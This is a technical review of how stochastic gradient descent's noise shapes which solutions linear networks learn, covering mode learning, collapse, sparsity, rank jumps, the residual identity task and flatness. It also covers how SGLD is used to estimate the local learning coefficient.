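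One conjecture in the paper cannot be right as stated. It gives a formula for the average of q at every time, equivalent to training without noise but with weight decay of strength ηζ²/2. The formula gives the correct long-run average, but at the start it makes a small mode grow at the rate 2s − ηζ², which is the rate of the median run. By the equation above, the average grows at 2s + ηζ².

### Noise that fades as a mode is learned

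Corlouer, Semler and colleagues do not choose the strength of the noise. They derive it for SGD that draws fresh examples at every step. Consider one mode, an input with component x along its input direction, and a label error ξ of variance σ². The gradient for one layer's weight is the other layer's weight times

−[(s − q)x² + ξx]

The expression in brackets has average s − q. For Gaussian inputs, its variance is 2(s − q)² + σ². The first term comes from what the network has not yet learned, and the second from label noise. The formula for full weight matrices has the same two terms and does not require balanced or aligned weights. Without label noise, the gradient noise disappears at every solution. It also disappears wherever the other layers block the mode's signal, as they do at the origin.

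For a two-layer network with batches of B examples, noise adds variance to q at the rate

D = (4η/B) q² (2(s − q)² + σ²)

Corlouer, Semler and colleagues call D the diffusion along the mode. D is small at first because q is small. Without label noise, it peaks at q = s/2 and falls to zero once the network has learned the mode. With four layers, the peak is at q = 0.6s. The peak disappears if the label noise is too strong. In a two-layer network, this happens when σ² exceeds s²/4, so label noise of variance 0.1 would remove the peak for a mode of strength 0.4.

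They describe the peak in D as a sign that the network is about to finish learning a mode. The peak does come before the end, but without label noise D is exactly 2η/B times the square of dq/dt, so the noise is strongest when the mode is growing fastest. Measuring the mode's growth would therefore give the same information as the peak.

Their main experiments used 12 × 12 weight matrices and modes of strength 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4, with η = 0.005 and one example per batch. The measured diffusion peaked while each mode was growing, as predicted, and its maximum was proportional to η and to 1/B. They also trained a six-layer network on five modes. Both SGD and gradient descent learned the modes from strongest to weakest, but SGD took longer.

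Whether gradient noise caused the delay is less clear. In the two-layer case with these settings, noise lowers the growth rate of log q for the strongest mode only from 2 to 1.99. Yet in one comparison, SGD took 200 units of time to learn all the modes, while a simulation of the continuous equation took 30. The equation includes the noise, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The scale of the loss may be one cause. Many software packages average the squared error over the outputs by default. With 12 outputs, this would make training six times slower than in the theory.

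The paper also derives the distribution of q at the end of training. Without label noise, all the probability collects at q = s, where gradient descent would also end. The SGD runs agreed. Simulations of the continuous equation gave a wider distribution, which narrowed as the simulation steps got smaller. Isotropic noise gave an even wider one. With label noise, q fluctuates around s, and in a two-layer network its variance is about ησ²s/B.

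Corlouer, Semler and colleagues place the average of q slightly above s, which appears to be the wrong direction. They take the average to be the point where the average drift is zero. But the pull back towards s is stronger from above than from below, so q spends more time below s. Chen and colleagues found the exact distribution for constant noise, and its average is ηζ²/2 below s. The difference hardly matters in practice. With one example per batch, η = 0.005, σ² = 0.1 and s = 1, the shift is 0.00025, while the typical fluctuation is 0.022.

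Real networks are neither aligned nor balanced at the start, so the researchers tested both assumptions. Most interactions between different modes stayed small, but a few rose briefly while the network was learning a mode. From ordinary random weights, the imbalance between layers shrank relative to the weights, mainly because the weights grew. The measured diffusion still had roughly the predicted shape, with either 12 or 24 neurons in each hidden layer.

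### Why one analysis finds collapse and the other does not

Corlouer, Semler and colleagues conclude that noise changes the timing of the stages but not their order. In the analysis by Chen and colleagues, noise can prevent a stage from happening at all. For two layers, the two noise models turn out to be compatible. The diffusion in the first is 4ηζ²q², which is the same as the formula for D if

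ζ² = (2(s − q)² + σ²)/B

The difference is in how strong the noise is. Near q = 0 without label noise, a mode collapses only if s is below ηs²/B. With η = 0.005 and B = 1, this requires s to be above 200, so none of the modes in the experiments was anywhere near collapse. Adding enough label noise to remove the mode of strength 0.4 would take a standard deviation of about 12.6, more than thirty times the strength of the mode. (This comparison uses only the diffusion. The paper's printed formulas for the extra drift caused by noise disagree with each other, and for two layers they do not vanish at q = 0, as they should.)

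The threshold of ηζ²/2 is special to two layers, so it does not explain how a deeper linear network could lose a mode permanently. Suppose that each of k balanced layers contributes a weight θ to a mode, so that q = θ^k, and that the noise has constant strength. Near zero, the signal raises log θ at a rate proportional to θ^(k−2), while the noise lowers it at a rate proportional to θ^(2k−4). For two layers both rates are constant, and the mode grows only if the signal's rate is larger. For three or more, the noise term vanishes faster than the signal, so any real mode grows, however slowly, once θ is close enough to zero.

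The data differ as well. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues draw fresh examples at every step, so the labels contain no spurious modes that a network could learn by fitting a fixed dataset. Only one linear function minimises their loss, and it is the teacher's. If SGD reaches a minimum in this setting, it has to learn that function, with or without noise. The experiments can show whether noise disturbs the order of learning, but not whether it selects among functions that fit equally well. (A later section takes up the evidence from nonlinear networks that noise makes little difference.)

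### Sparse solutions in diagonal linear networks

When several functions fit the data, noise can determine which one training finds. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2021) studies a regression with more coefficients than examples, in which many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly. In a diagonal linear network, each input's coefficient is u² − v², where u and v are two weights. This is equivalent to giving each input its own two-weight chain. All the weights start at the same small positive value α, so every coefficient starts at zero.

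The solution that gradient descent finds with very small steps depends on α. If α is small, it approximately minimises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which tends to make most of them zero. If α is large, it approximately minimises the sum of their squares, which spreads the effect over many inputs. Pesme and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the continuous version of SGD ends where gradient descent would have ended from the smaller value

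α exp(−2ηm ∫L dt)

where m is the mean square of the input in question and L is the loss, integrated over the whole of training.

This formula follows from how the product uv changes. Without noise, log u and log v change by equal and opposite amounts, so uv stays at α². Noise affects each weight in proportion to its size, so, as with geometric Brownian motion, it lowers the average of each logarithm by half the variance. The two decreases add, and uv shrinks by a factor of exp(−4ηm ∫L dt), the square of the factor in the formula.

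If η = 0.1, m = 1 and the loss integral is 10, SGD behaves as if its weights had started at about 14% of their actual size. Slower convergence makes the integral larger and the effect stronger. Unlike stochastic collapse, the effect has no threshold, and it stops once the network fits the data, because there is no label noise to keep the gradients noisy. Pesme and colleagues tested it with 40 examples and 100 inputs, of which only five affected the output. SGD's solutions predicted new data better than gradient descent's at every initial scale they report.

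The proof applies to a continuous equation and requires a small learning rate. In *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues (2026) instead keep the learning rate fixed and let the number of inputs grow. They derive another equation for the same networks and prove that the loss curves of SGD approach its predictions as the number of inputs grows. In their simulations, this equation also tracked SGD more closely than the equation of Pesme and colleagues when the learning rate was large.

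This makes continuous models of SGD more credible at realistic learning rates, but it is not new evidence for sparsity. Training uses a fresh example at every step, so the data determine the solution, which they do not in sparse regression. García Malaxechebarría and colleagues prove that the loss falls to zero exponentially fast for small enough learning rates, but their proof covers only the case where all the correct coefficients equal 1, so there are none for the noise to remove.

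### Jumps from higher to lower rank

Weight decay changes what happens in deeper networks. *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2023) combines it with SGD in matrix completion, where the network is trained on some entries of a matrix and must predict the rest. This is possible if the full matrix has low rank. Finding the lowest-rank matrix that matches the known entries is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always works.

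With weight decay of strength γ, a network with k layers incurs a penalty of at least γk s^(2/k) for a mode of strength s. For two layers, this penalty is proportional to s, and every local minimum is global. With more layers, the penalty has infinite slope at s = 0. If increasing s lowers the error at a rate of 1, then with three layers and γ = 0.1, the penalty on a mode weaker than 0.027 exceeds the reduction in error. A mode at zero strength therefore stays there, and the loss can have local minima of several ranks.

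A small γ keeps gradient descent away from minima whose rank is too low to fit the data. But gradient descent can still get stuck at a minimum whose rank is too high, where the learned matrix matches the known entries but predicts the missing ones wrongly. Wang and Jacot prove that SGD can jump from these minima to lower-rank ones, but not back. For each rank r, they define a region that contains all the minima of rank r or less. If γ and then η are chosen small enough, no sequence of batches takes SGD out of this region. For r ≥ 1, SGD eventually enters the region with probability one, wherever it starts.

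SGD cannot leave a low-rank region because a weak mode receives almost no gradient in a deep network, while weight decay keeps shrinking it at a constant relative rate. Wang and Jacot show that SGD can enter such a region through an unlikely series of batches. Their SGD draws one known matrix entry at random per step. If all the draws over a long period come from the same r columns, the weights for the other columns receive no gradient, and weight decay shrinks them almost to zero. Isotropic noise, by contrast, always leaves some chance of a jump back to a higher rank.

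The theorem doesn't guarantee that SGD finds the right rank. It also applies with r = 1, so a network that trains forever ends up at rank 1 or 0 even if the true matrix has rank 3. The wait can also be extremely long, as acknowledged in the paper. For a 2 × 2 matrix with three known entries, γ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, SGD must draw from the same column for at least on the order of 50 steps in a row. Even for the column with two known entries, a run of 50 has a probability of only about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Developers usually shuffle the dataset and use every example once per pass, which may rule out such runs.

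Jumps can still happen much sooner than this argument suggests. With those settings, a three-layer network filling in a 2 × 2 matrix jumped to rank 1 after about 2,000 steps. Wang and Jacot started further runs from different points in this run, with γ reduced to 0.001 and η to 0.02. Only the runs that started after the jump filled in the missing entry correctly. On a harder version of the task, all five four-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, each at a different time, but none of the five three-layer networks did.

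In this task, SGD jumps from a rank-2 solution to a rank-1 solution that is no more degenerate, so the jumps do not follow the Bayesian preference for degeneracy. Both solutions match the three known entries almost exactly, and at either one, small changes to the weights can alter those entries independently. Without weight decay, the loss is therefore locally a sum of three squares in suitable coordinates, and λ is 3/2 in both cases. In larger matrices, the lower-rank solution may also be the more degenerate one. A 10 × 10 matrix of rank 1 has only 19 degrees of freedom, so if the network is trained on 50 of its entries, the Hessian at a balanced rank-1 solution has at most 19 curved directions, whereas a solution of higher rank can have up to 50.

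## A residual network that learns the identity function

In the last section's matrix-completion task, SGD jumped between solutions that filled in the missing entry differently. SGD can also favor one solution over another when both compute exactly the same function. *Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a network trained to return its input unchanged.

The network has two layers with residual connections and no activation function. It computes

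f(x) = (I + W₂)(I + W₁)x

where I is the identity matrix and SGD trains the d × d matrices W₁ and W₂. The inputs have variance 1 in every direction. Each label is the input plus random noise with mean zero, and every batch contains fresh examples. The best possible function is therefore the identity, which the network computes if both weight matrices are zero. He and colleagues used this case to motivate residual networks when they introduced them. They expected that pushing the weights to zero would be easier than building the identity out of nonlinear layers.

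Zero weights are only one solution. The first layer, I + W₁, can be any invertible matrix A, as long as the second layer is its inverse. These solutions form a smooth set with d² dimensions, and the average loss and λ are the same at all of them. Near any solution, small changes to the weights can alter each of the d² entries of the product of the two layers independently, so in suitable coordinates the loss is a sum of d² squares and λ is d²/2. If SGD reaches some of these solutions more often than others, a lower λ cannot be the reason.

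### Drift along the curve of solutions

With one-dimensional inputs, this is the two-weight network with output abx, where a = 1 + w₁ and b = 1 + w₂. The correct output is x, and the label noise ξ has variance 1. The solutions lie on the curve ab = 1. On this curve the error on each example consists only of label noise, and the gradient with respect to (a, b) is

−2ξx (b, a)

The vector (b, a) is perpendicular to the curve, so no batch moves the weights along the curve. The gradient noise vanishes in the degenerate direction, as it did in the earlier landscapes.

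SGD still moves along the curve. In runs with η = 0.01 and one example per batch, Arditi and colleagues found that the weights quickly reached the curve, then drifted slowly along it to a = b = 1 or a = b = −1, depending on where they started. Gradient noise on the curve is lowest at these two points. The expected squared norm of the gradient is 4(a² + 1/a²), which is 17 at a = 2 and 8 at a = ±1.

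The quantity a² − b² shows where the drift comes from. Let G be the derivative of the batch loss with respect to the product ab. A step of SGD replaces a with a − ηGb and b with b − ηGa. Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations*, multiply this out and find that each step changes a² − b² by an exact factor:

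new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²G²) × old (a² − b²)

The terms of order η cancel, so gradient descent with infinitely small steps would keep a² − b² constant. A finite step moves a² − b² slightly closer to zero, whatever the sign of the noise. Points with the same a² − b² lie on a hyperbola, and SGD steps along a straight line tangent to it. This tangent lies on the side of the hyperbola where a and b are more nearly equal in size.

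On the curve of solutions, G² averages 4/B for batches of B examples. With the settings above, a² − b² shrinks by about 0.04% per step. A run that starts on the curve at a = 2 takes about 1,700 steps to halve a² − b² and about 9,000 to bring a down to 1.03. At a = 2, the distance from the curve shrinks by 8.5% per step, about 200 times as fast as a² − b². Halving the learning rate cuts the drift per step to a quarter.

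The loss x₁⁴x₂⁴ had a similar term of order η², but its noise died out as SGD approached the axis, and the run stopped before the term had much cumulative effect. In the residual network, the label noise persists on the curve.

With a flat prior, a Bayesian learner's posterior would spread along the curve rather than concentrate at the same two points. Its density along the curve is proportional to 1/√(a² + b²), because the valley is narrower where the loss is more strongly curved. The density at a = 1 is about 1.5 times the density at a = 2, and this ratio does not grow with more data.

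### The entropic term

The cancellation above is specific to a product of two weights. For other networks, Arditi and colleagues use an approximation that adds a penalty to the loss.

Let g be the gradient of a loss L at w, and H its Hessian. Gradient flow, which follows the slope continuously, moves in time η from w to approximately

w − ηg + (η²/2)Hg

A step of gradient descent goes to w − ηg, so it lacks the last term. Adding (η/4)‖g‖² to L gives a loss whose gradient flow matches the step more closely. The added term has gradient (η/2)Hg, and descending it for time η cancels the last term. Barrett and Dherin derived this correction for gradient descent in 2021.

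Each step of SGD is a step of gradient descent on the loss of one batch, so the same correction applies with the batch's gradient in place of g. Averaging over batches gives the entropic term

S = (η/4) E‖batch gradient‖²

At a solution the gradient over all the data is zero, so S is η/(4B) times the expected squared gradient on a single example. In the one-dimensional case, S equals (η/B)(a² + 1/a²), with minima at a = ±1. Descending S shrinks a² − b² by a fraction 4η²/B per step, which agrees with the exact calculation.

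When η is small, the ordinary loss is by far the larger of the two terms, so SGD should first reach the set of solutions and then move within it to where S is lowest. The averaging step is the weak point in the derivation, because the correction matches each batch's step separately, and this does not prove that a long series of random steps follows the slope of the average. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows when minimising the sum of the two terms correctly predicts where SGD ends.

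### Fourth roots of the noise

With more dimensions, the label noise can be stronger in some directions than in others. Let vᵢ be its variance in direction i, scaled so that the variances average 1. Suppose the first layer multiplies direction i by sᵢ and the second layer multiplies it by 1/sᵢ. The entropic term is then

S = (ηd/B) Σ (sᵢ² + vᵢ/sᵢ²)

The first part comes from the second layer's gradient, which is the label noise times the output of the first layer. The second part comes from the first layer's gradient, which contains the label noise passed back through the second layer. Setting the derivative to zero gives sᵢ⁴ = vᵢ, so each singular value of the first layer should be the fourth root of a noise variance. A direction with noise variance 4 gets a factor of 1.41 in the first layer and 0.71 in the second. For a variance of 1/4, the two factors swap.

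For a general first layer A, the term S depends only on the matrix AᵀA. Applying any rotation or reflection U after the first layer leaves S unchanged, provided the second layer undoes U. The entropic term therefore fixes how much the first layer stretches each input direction, but not how it orients the result.

If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the first layer's singular values should all be 1, making the layer an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection). Arditi and colleagues tested this with 16 random seeds, using d = 16, η = 0.02 and B = 64. After two million steps, the first layers were close to orthogonal but not to the identity. Their eigenvalues lay near the unit circle in the complex plane, mostly in its right half, because the networks had started near the identity. Larger initial weights spread the eigenvalues around more of the circle.

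For unequal noise, they trained five networks with η = 0.005 and B = 16. The singular values closely followed the fourth-root law and varied very little between runs. Without weight decay, the prediction does not depend on the learning rate or the batch size, which affect only how long SGD takes to reach the predicted solution.

### Adding weight decay

Weight decay of strength γ penalises W₁ and W₂, so it favours the solution with zero weights. When the noise is equal, this does not conflict with S, because the identity is an orthogonal matrix. At γ = 0.01, the first layers of the 16 networks ended close to the identity.

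Some runs with larger initial weights ended elsewhere. The solutions form two pieces, one where the determinant of the first layer is positive and one where it is negative. Like the two branches of the curve ab = 1, they are not connected by any continuous path of solutions. On the negative piece, weight decay favours a reflection, which has one eigenvalue of −1 and the rest equal to 1.

With unequal noise, weight decay and the entropic term pull towards different solutions. The cost of each factor s becomes

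(ηd/B)(s² + v/s²) + γ((s − 1)² + (1/s − 1)²)

and its minimum lies strictly between 1 and the fourth root of v. For v = 4, the settings of the five-run experiment and γ = 0.01 give s = 1.26, instead of 1.41 without weight decay. The trained networks again matched the predicted values closely. Stronger weight decay brings the layers closer to the identity, but no finite amount gets them all the way there.

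### Noise balance between layers

An earlier theory leads to the same fourth-root law without the entropic term. In *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024) consider continuous changes to the weights that leave the loss on every example unchanged, such as multiplying a and dividing b by the same factor. Gradient flow conserves a quantity for each such symmetry, in this example a² − b². They prove that, for a broad class of symmetries, gradient noise makes the conserved quantity drift, and that the drift is zero at exactly one point along the symmetry direction.

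They call this point a noise equilibrium because the noise in the different groups of weights balances there. In the two-weight network on the curve ab = 1, the noise variance of a's gradient is proportional to b² and that of b's gradient to a², so the noise balances where a² = b². The equilibrium can also lie at infinity. If a network's output does not change when all its weights grow by the same factor, as with some normalisation methods, gradient noise makes the weights grow without limit unless weight decay stops them.

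For a two-layer linear network without weight decay, the balance condition at a solution is a matrix equation involving the covariances of the inputs and the label noise. In the identity task it reduces to the fourth-root law, (AᵀA)² = Σ, where Σ is the covariance of the label noise. Ziyin and colleagues work with a continuous random equation for SGD instead of averaging a corrected loss, so the agreement between the two methods adds some support to the entropic approximation.

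In deeper linear networks, neighbouring layers must balance in the same way. Arditi and colleagues show that only the first and last layers then depend on the direction of the noise. In a three-layer network, the first layer's singular values are proportional to the fourth roots of the variances, and the last layer's to the inverses of those roots. The middle layer scales every direction by the cube root of the average noise standard deviation and applies an arbitrary rotation or reflection. Six trained three-layer networks followed the prediction, as did networks with four and five layers.

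Ziyin and colleagues also tested the two-layer condition in nonlinear networks. They trained a tanh network to reproduce 40 inputs, with noise of variance 5 on the first output and 1 on the others. After 10,000 steps of SGD, the two layers were aligned approximately as the linear theory predicts, whereas gradient descent produced a very different hidden representation. SGD also aligned the layers in networks with ReLU and swish activations.

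### Factoring the weights

The outcome changes if each weight matrix is a product, W₁ = A₁B₁ and W₂ = A₂B₂, where all the factors are d × d. The network can still compute the same functions, but the gradient of each factor now contains the other factor in its product, so every example's gradient is zero when all four factors are zero. The entropic term is then also zero, and Arditi and colleagues prove that it is zero at no other solution. They therefore predict that the weights shrink to zero even without weight decay, consistent with the stochastic collapse of single neurons.

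To test this, they started factored and ordinary networks at the same nonzero solution and trained both for 800,000 steps without weight decay. They also trained ReLU versions starting from the same matrices. The table gives the typical size of what the residual branches add to the signal, relative to the input and summed over the two layers, averaged over six runs.

| Weights | Activation | Equal noise | Unequal noise |
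|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 0.91 | 1.20 |
| Ordinary | ReLU | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Factored | none | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| Factored | ReLU | 0.0028 | 0.0030 |

The factored networks also computed functions closer to the identity. Among networks without activation functions, the typical error was 0.14% of the size of the input for the factored networks and 0.8% for the ordinary ones. This fits the theory, since gradient noise keeps disturbing the ordinary network at every solution but fades in the factored one.

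The factored network collapses to the solution with the most degenerate Hessian, but λ is no lower there than at the other solutions. With one-dimensional inputs, the network has four weights, and its loss is (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + u₁v₁u₂v₂)² plus a constant. The Hessian is zero at the origin and has rank one at every other solution, yet λ is 1/2 at all of them. The origin shares this value because the surface of other solutions passes through it. The loss grows as the fourth power of the distance from the origin in most directions, which by itself would give the larger value λ = 4/4 = 1. The collapse is therefore another case in which SGD strongly favors a solution and the learning coefficient does not explain why.

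Aladrah and colleagues choose a parametrisation to influence which solutions SGD finds. They replace each weight of a model with v(3u² − v² + 3)/2, where u and v are the trained parameters. Their theory predicts that SGD then favours weights of −1 and +1 without any added penalty, and their simulations agree.

### Flat and sharp minima

Before the work on the identity task, theorists had studied how label noise moves SGD along sets of minima. Blanc and colleagues showed in 2020 that label noise acts like a penalty near solutions that fit the training data exactly. Damian, Ma and Lee proved in 2021 that SGD with label noise prefers flat minima. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2022) presents a general framework for motion along a set of minima.

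Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, point out that the earlier results on label noise cover only networks with a single output. For these networks, low gradient noise and flatness are the same thing, because the noise covariance at a solution is proportional to the Hessian. The expected squared gradient is therefore proportional to the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, a common measure of sharpness.

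With several outputs, SGD can move from the flattest solution to a sharper one. In the identity network, the sharpness is proportional to the sum of sᵢ² + 1/sᵢ², which is smallest when every sᵢ is 1. The entropic term instead contains sᵢ² + vᵢ/sᵢ², where vᵢ is the noise variance in direction i, because noisier outputs contribute more to the gradient noise. For a direction with noise variance 0.01, SGD should settle at s² = 0.1, which raises that direction's term in the sharpness sum from 2 to 10.1.

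Xu and colleagues solve this problem for linear networks of any depth and any linear teacher. Every minimum of the loss with the entropic term has the same sharpness, so the starting point should not affect the result. This sharpness is the lowest possible if the noise is equally strong in all output directions. Otherwise it increases with the ratio κ between the largest and smallest noise variance, at least as fast as √κ and at most in proportion to κ.

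One of their experiments used a three-layer network with two outputs, where the noise had a standard deviation of 10 on one output and 0.1 on the other. For these values, their formula gives a solution more than 20 times as sharp as the flattest one. The sharpness rose during training, as predicted, and stopped rising when they switched from SGD to gradient descent. With equal noise on both outputs, the sharpness settled at the predicted minimum. Small ReLU networks, recurrent networks and transformers also reached sharper solutions when the noise was more unequal.

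These results make it hard to defend the general claim that SGD tends toward flat minima. In the cases that Xu and colleagues solve, SGD moves toward low gradient noise, and whether this leads to a flat or a sharp minimum depends on the labels. Their theory does not cover training at large learning rates, where sharp minima can become unstable, as in the one-parameter landscapes.

The theory also solves for the minimum of the entropic loss rather than the motion of SGD, and Arditi and colleagues found a case where the two disagree. They used a two-dimensional identity task whose inputs varied more in one direction than in the other. SGD ended close to the predicted AᵀA when the axes of the inputs and the label noise lined up. When the axes were 45° apart, the error was larger, and it grew as the variances became more unequal. Reducing the learning rate from 0.02 to 0.005 did not remove the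 error. Smaller steps should make the neglected higher-order terms less important, so the cause may be the averaging over batches. The formula of Xu and colleagues allows inputs and noise with any axes, but it may not describe SGD when those axes are misaligned.

### The same function with different layers

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained network computes its outputs, often by examining one layer at a time. The identity task is a useful test of this approach because the function is completely known.

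Suppose two ordinary networks train with equal noise and no weight decay. Both compute the identity, but their hidden layers differ by a rotation or reflection unrelated to the task. Comparing them neuron by neuron would suggest that they work differently. Comparing the lengths of their hidden vectors and the angles between them would show that the networks match, because those lengths and angles depend only on AᵀA.

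Unequal label noise could lead to a worse mistake. The identity treats all input directions alike, but the first layer amplifies the directions with the noisiest labels. A researcher who took large singular values as a sign that a direction matters more to the network's output would be measuring label noise. In a factored network, the same researcher would find residual branches that do almost nothing.

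Arditi and colleagues note that the ambiguity exists in any deep network, because later layers can undo an invertible change to the representation computed by earlier layers, leaving the function the same. Real architectures limit which changes are possible, since a ReLU layer cannot undo an arbitrary rotation as a linear layer can. The precise predictions come from linear networks trained on fresh examples with plain SGD at a constant learning rate, and the ReLU experiments on the identity task tested only the effect of factoring. Arditi and colleagues leave open how momentum, Adam, a changing learning rate or a fixed dataset would affect which solution training finds.

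## Estimating degeneracy in a trained network

A short argument showed that λ = d²/2 for the identity task in the last section. Nobody has such an argument for an image classifier or a language model, so researchers estimate λ from the loss at points around the trained weights.

### Why the Hessian is not enough

Half the number of nonzero Hessian eigenvalues is a lower bound on λ, but counting the zero eigenvalues does not determine λ itself, as the table of losses in the first section shows. In trained networks, the count also depends on the cutoff, because many eigenvalues are close to zero but not exactly zero.

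The trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, also fails as a measure of degeneracy, because rescaling the two-weight network changes the trace but not λ. The trace measures sensitivity to random noise. Adding Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every weight raises the loss on average by about σ²/2 times the trace. The estimator of Lau and colleagues also averages a rise in loss, but its perturbations are larger in flat directions than in steep ones.

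### The estimator

The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ (average of L(w) − L(w*))

where w* is the trained setting, L is the average loss on the n training examples and β is called the inverse temperature. The average runs over settings w drawn with a density proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

This is a Bayesian posterior with two changes. A β below 1 weakens the influence of the data, and a pull of strength γ toward w* keeps the samples local.

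For a single weight w with loss w^(2k), if we ignore the pull and write t for nβ, the sampling density is proportional to exp(−t w^(2k)). The function w exp(−t w^(2k)) tends to zero as w goes to ±∞, so its derivative, (1 − 2kt w^(2k)) exp(−t w^(2k)), integrates to zero. The average of t w^(2k) is therefore 1/(2k), and the estimator returns 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. Multiplying the loss by a positive constant doesn't change the estimate, because samples stay closer to the minimum when the loss is steeper, which exactly offsets the multiplication. When the loss is a sum of terms in separate weights, their contributions add, so w₁² + w₂⁴ gives 3/4.

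Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n, following Watanabe. With 100,000 examples, β is 0.087 and nβ is about 8,700. At this temperature, the total loss over the dataset rises by about λ log n, while the random error from the finite dataset grows only as the square root of λ log n.

The samples can have a much higher loss than the minimum. For a network with 1.9 million weights trained on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, Lau and colleagues estimated λ at around 1,000. That corresponds to an average loss across the samples about 0.18 higher than the loss at w*, although the trained network misclassified fewer than one training image in 10,000.

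### Running the sampler

SGLD draws the samples as follows, with δ for its step size:

1. Start at w = w*.
2. Draw a batch of m examples and record its loss.
3. Add (δ/2)(γ(w* − w) − nβ g(w)) to the weights, where g is the batch's gradient, plus Gaussian noise of variance δ in every direction.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and discard the early part of the chain.
5. Average the remaining losses, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ.

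A single direction with curvature c, where the loss is cw²/2, shows what each setting does. The correct contribution is 1/2. With the pull, it becomes

½ × nβc / (nβc + γ)

so directions with curvature well below γ/(nβ) hardly count. In the MNIST experiment γ was 100, and a direction with curvature 0.018 counted half as much as it should. If γ is too small, however, the chain can wander off to a different part of the landscape. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the pull leaves λ unchanged for suitable γ, but they have no proof.

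The chain also needs time to spread out from w*. After T steps, a direction of curvature c has reached a fraction 1 − exp(−δnβcT) of its full contribution. Lau and colleagues estimated λ for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with δ = 2 × 10⁻⁷ and chains of 3,000 steps, and kept the last tenth of each chain. With these settings, directions of curvature 1, 0.1 and 0.01 contribute 0.46, 0.12 and 0.01 respectively, when each should contribute 0.5. Lau and colleagues advise running the chain until the loss is completely flat, and warn that even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate.

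Larger steps would spread the samples faster, but they overshoot. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) calculates this effect for the loss w². In this report's notation, finite steps divide the estimate by 1 − δnβc/4, so at δnβc = 0.2 the expected value is 0.526 instead of 0.5. Cai's simulation gave 0.528. The chain diverges once δnβc exceeds 4.

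Lau and colleagues recommend choosing a step size at which an exact sampler would accept 90–95% of the proposed steps. (They tell readers to increase the step size when acceptance is lower, which must be a slip, since low acceptance means that the steps are too large.)

### Tests against known values

The earliest tests used losses with two weights and 1,000 examples. For a loss proportional to w₁²w₂⁴, where λ is 0.25, the average estimate over ten SGLD runs was 0.14, with a standard deviation of 0.12. For w₁²w₂⁶ it was 0.11 instead of 0.17, and for a single squared weight it was 0.45 or 0.47 instead of 0.5. A more thorough sampler also underestimated λ in every case. The estimates ranked the losses correctly but were off by at least a third for the most degenerate ones.

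Some of this error arises because λ is defined in the limit of ever smaller losses. For w₁²w₂², λ is 1/2, but Cai calculates that even a perfect sampler would return 0.43 at nβ = 10,000. The multiplicity m = 2 causes this gap, which shrinks only logarithmically as nβ grows. By Cai's formula, the estimate would come within 0.01 of the true value only at nβ of about 10⁴¹. A crossing of two valleys can therefore look more degenerate than an ordinary point on either valley, even when λ is the same at both points.

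Estimates of λ can be tested at a realistic size on deep linear networks, because Aoyagi derived an exact formula for their λ in 2024. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, generated random deep linear networks with up to 40 hidden layers and from about a thousand to 100 million weights. The estimates closely matched the formula across this range, including when SGD had found the minimum. The later write-up by Lau and colleagues has results for 545 of about 600 runs, and some of the others diverged.

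Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest λ among all the best solutions, while the estimator measures λ at one solution picked at random. Furman and Lau expect the two values to be close but do not know that they are.

No exact value of λ is known for networks with activation functions, so Furman and Lau instead checked SGLD against a slower sampler that uses all the data at every step and corrects its own errors. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, the two samplers' estimates agreed at every dataset size from 100 to 100,000. This shows that small batches did little harm, but both estimates of λ could still be wrong by the same amount.

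In both tests, the network itself generated the labels, without noise, so the gradient at w* is zero on every example, and near w* it varies very little between batches. Real data can be much noisier, so these tests provide little evidence about how well the sampler works under strong gradient noise.

Furman and Lau also rescaled the layers of a ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, which should leave λ unchanged. Their estimate of λ stayed constant, but only because they adjusted each layer's step size by hand to undo the rescaling. In an ordinary trained network, nobody knows the right adjustment in advance.

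*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (August 2026) gives an algorithm that finds λ exactly for any polynomial in two variables, which will make small calibration tests easier. The paper also points out that SGLD is not guaranteed to converge, and that it is hard to tell whether a chain has converged without a known answer.

### Batch noise and unfinished training

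Each SGLD step contains minibatch gradient noise as well as the isotropic noise that the algorithm adds. If the gradient on one example has variance v in some direction, the minibatch noise raises the total noise variance there by a fraction δ(nβ)²v/(4m), and the estimate for that direction rises by the same fraction. For v = 1, this increase is 15% with the MNIST settings and 0.05% with the ResNet settings. In regression with label noise, v is proportional to the curvature at a minimum, so the estimate rises most in the directions with the highest curvature.

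A larger problem is that the estimator assumes a minimum, while researchers often apply it in the middle of training. If the loss still slopes at w*, the chain slides downhill, and the average loss can end up below the starting value. For a loss that is exactly linear with gradient g, Cai shows that the estimate is

−(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ

With 100,000 examples and γ = 100, a gradient of length 0.01 contributes about −75 to the estimate of λ. The true λ is always positive, so a negative estimate is easy to recognise as wrong. A moderate gradient is harder to notice because it may only make a positive estimate too small.

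The chain can leave a saddle point for a better solution nearby. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) reports that some chains did this when the step size was too large. The researchers chose a separate step size for each group of critical points with similar loss, and used the results to rank the points rather than as exact values.

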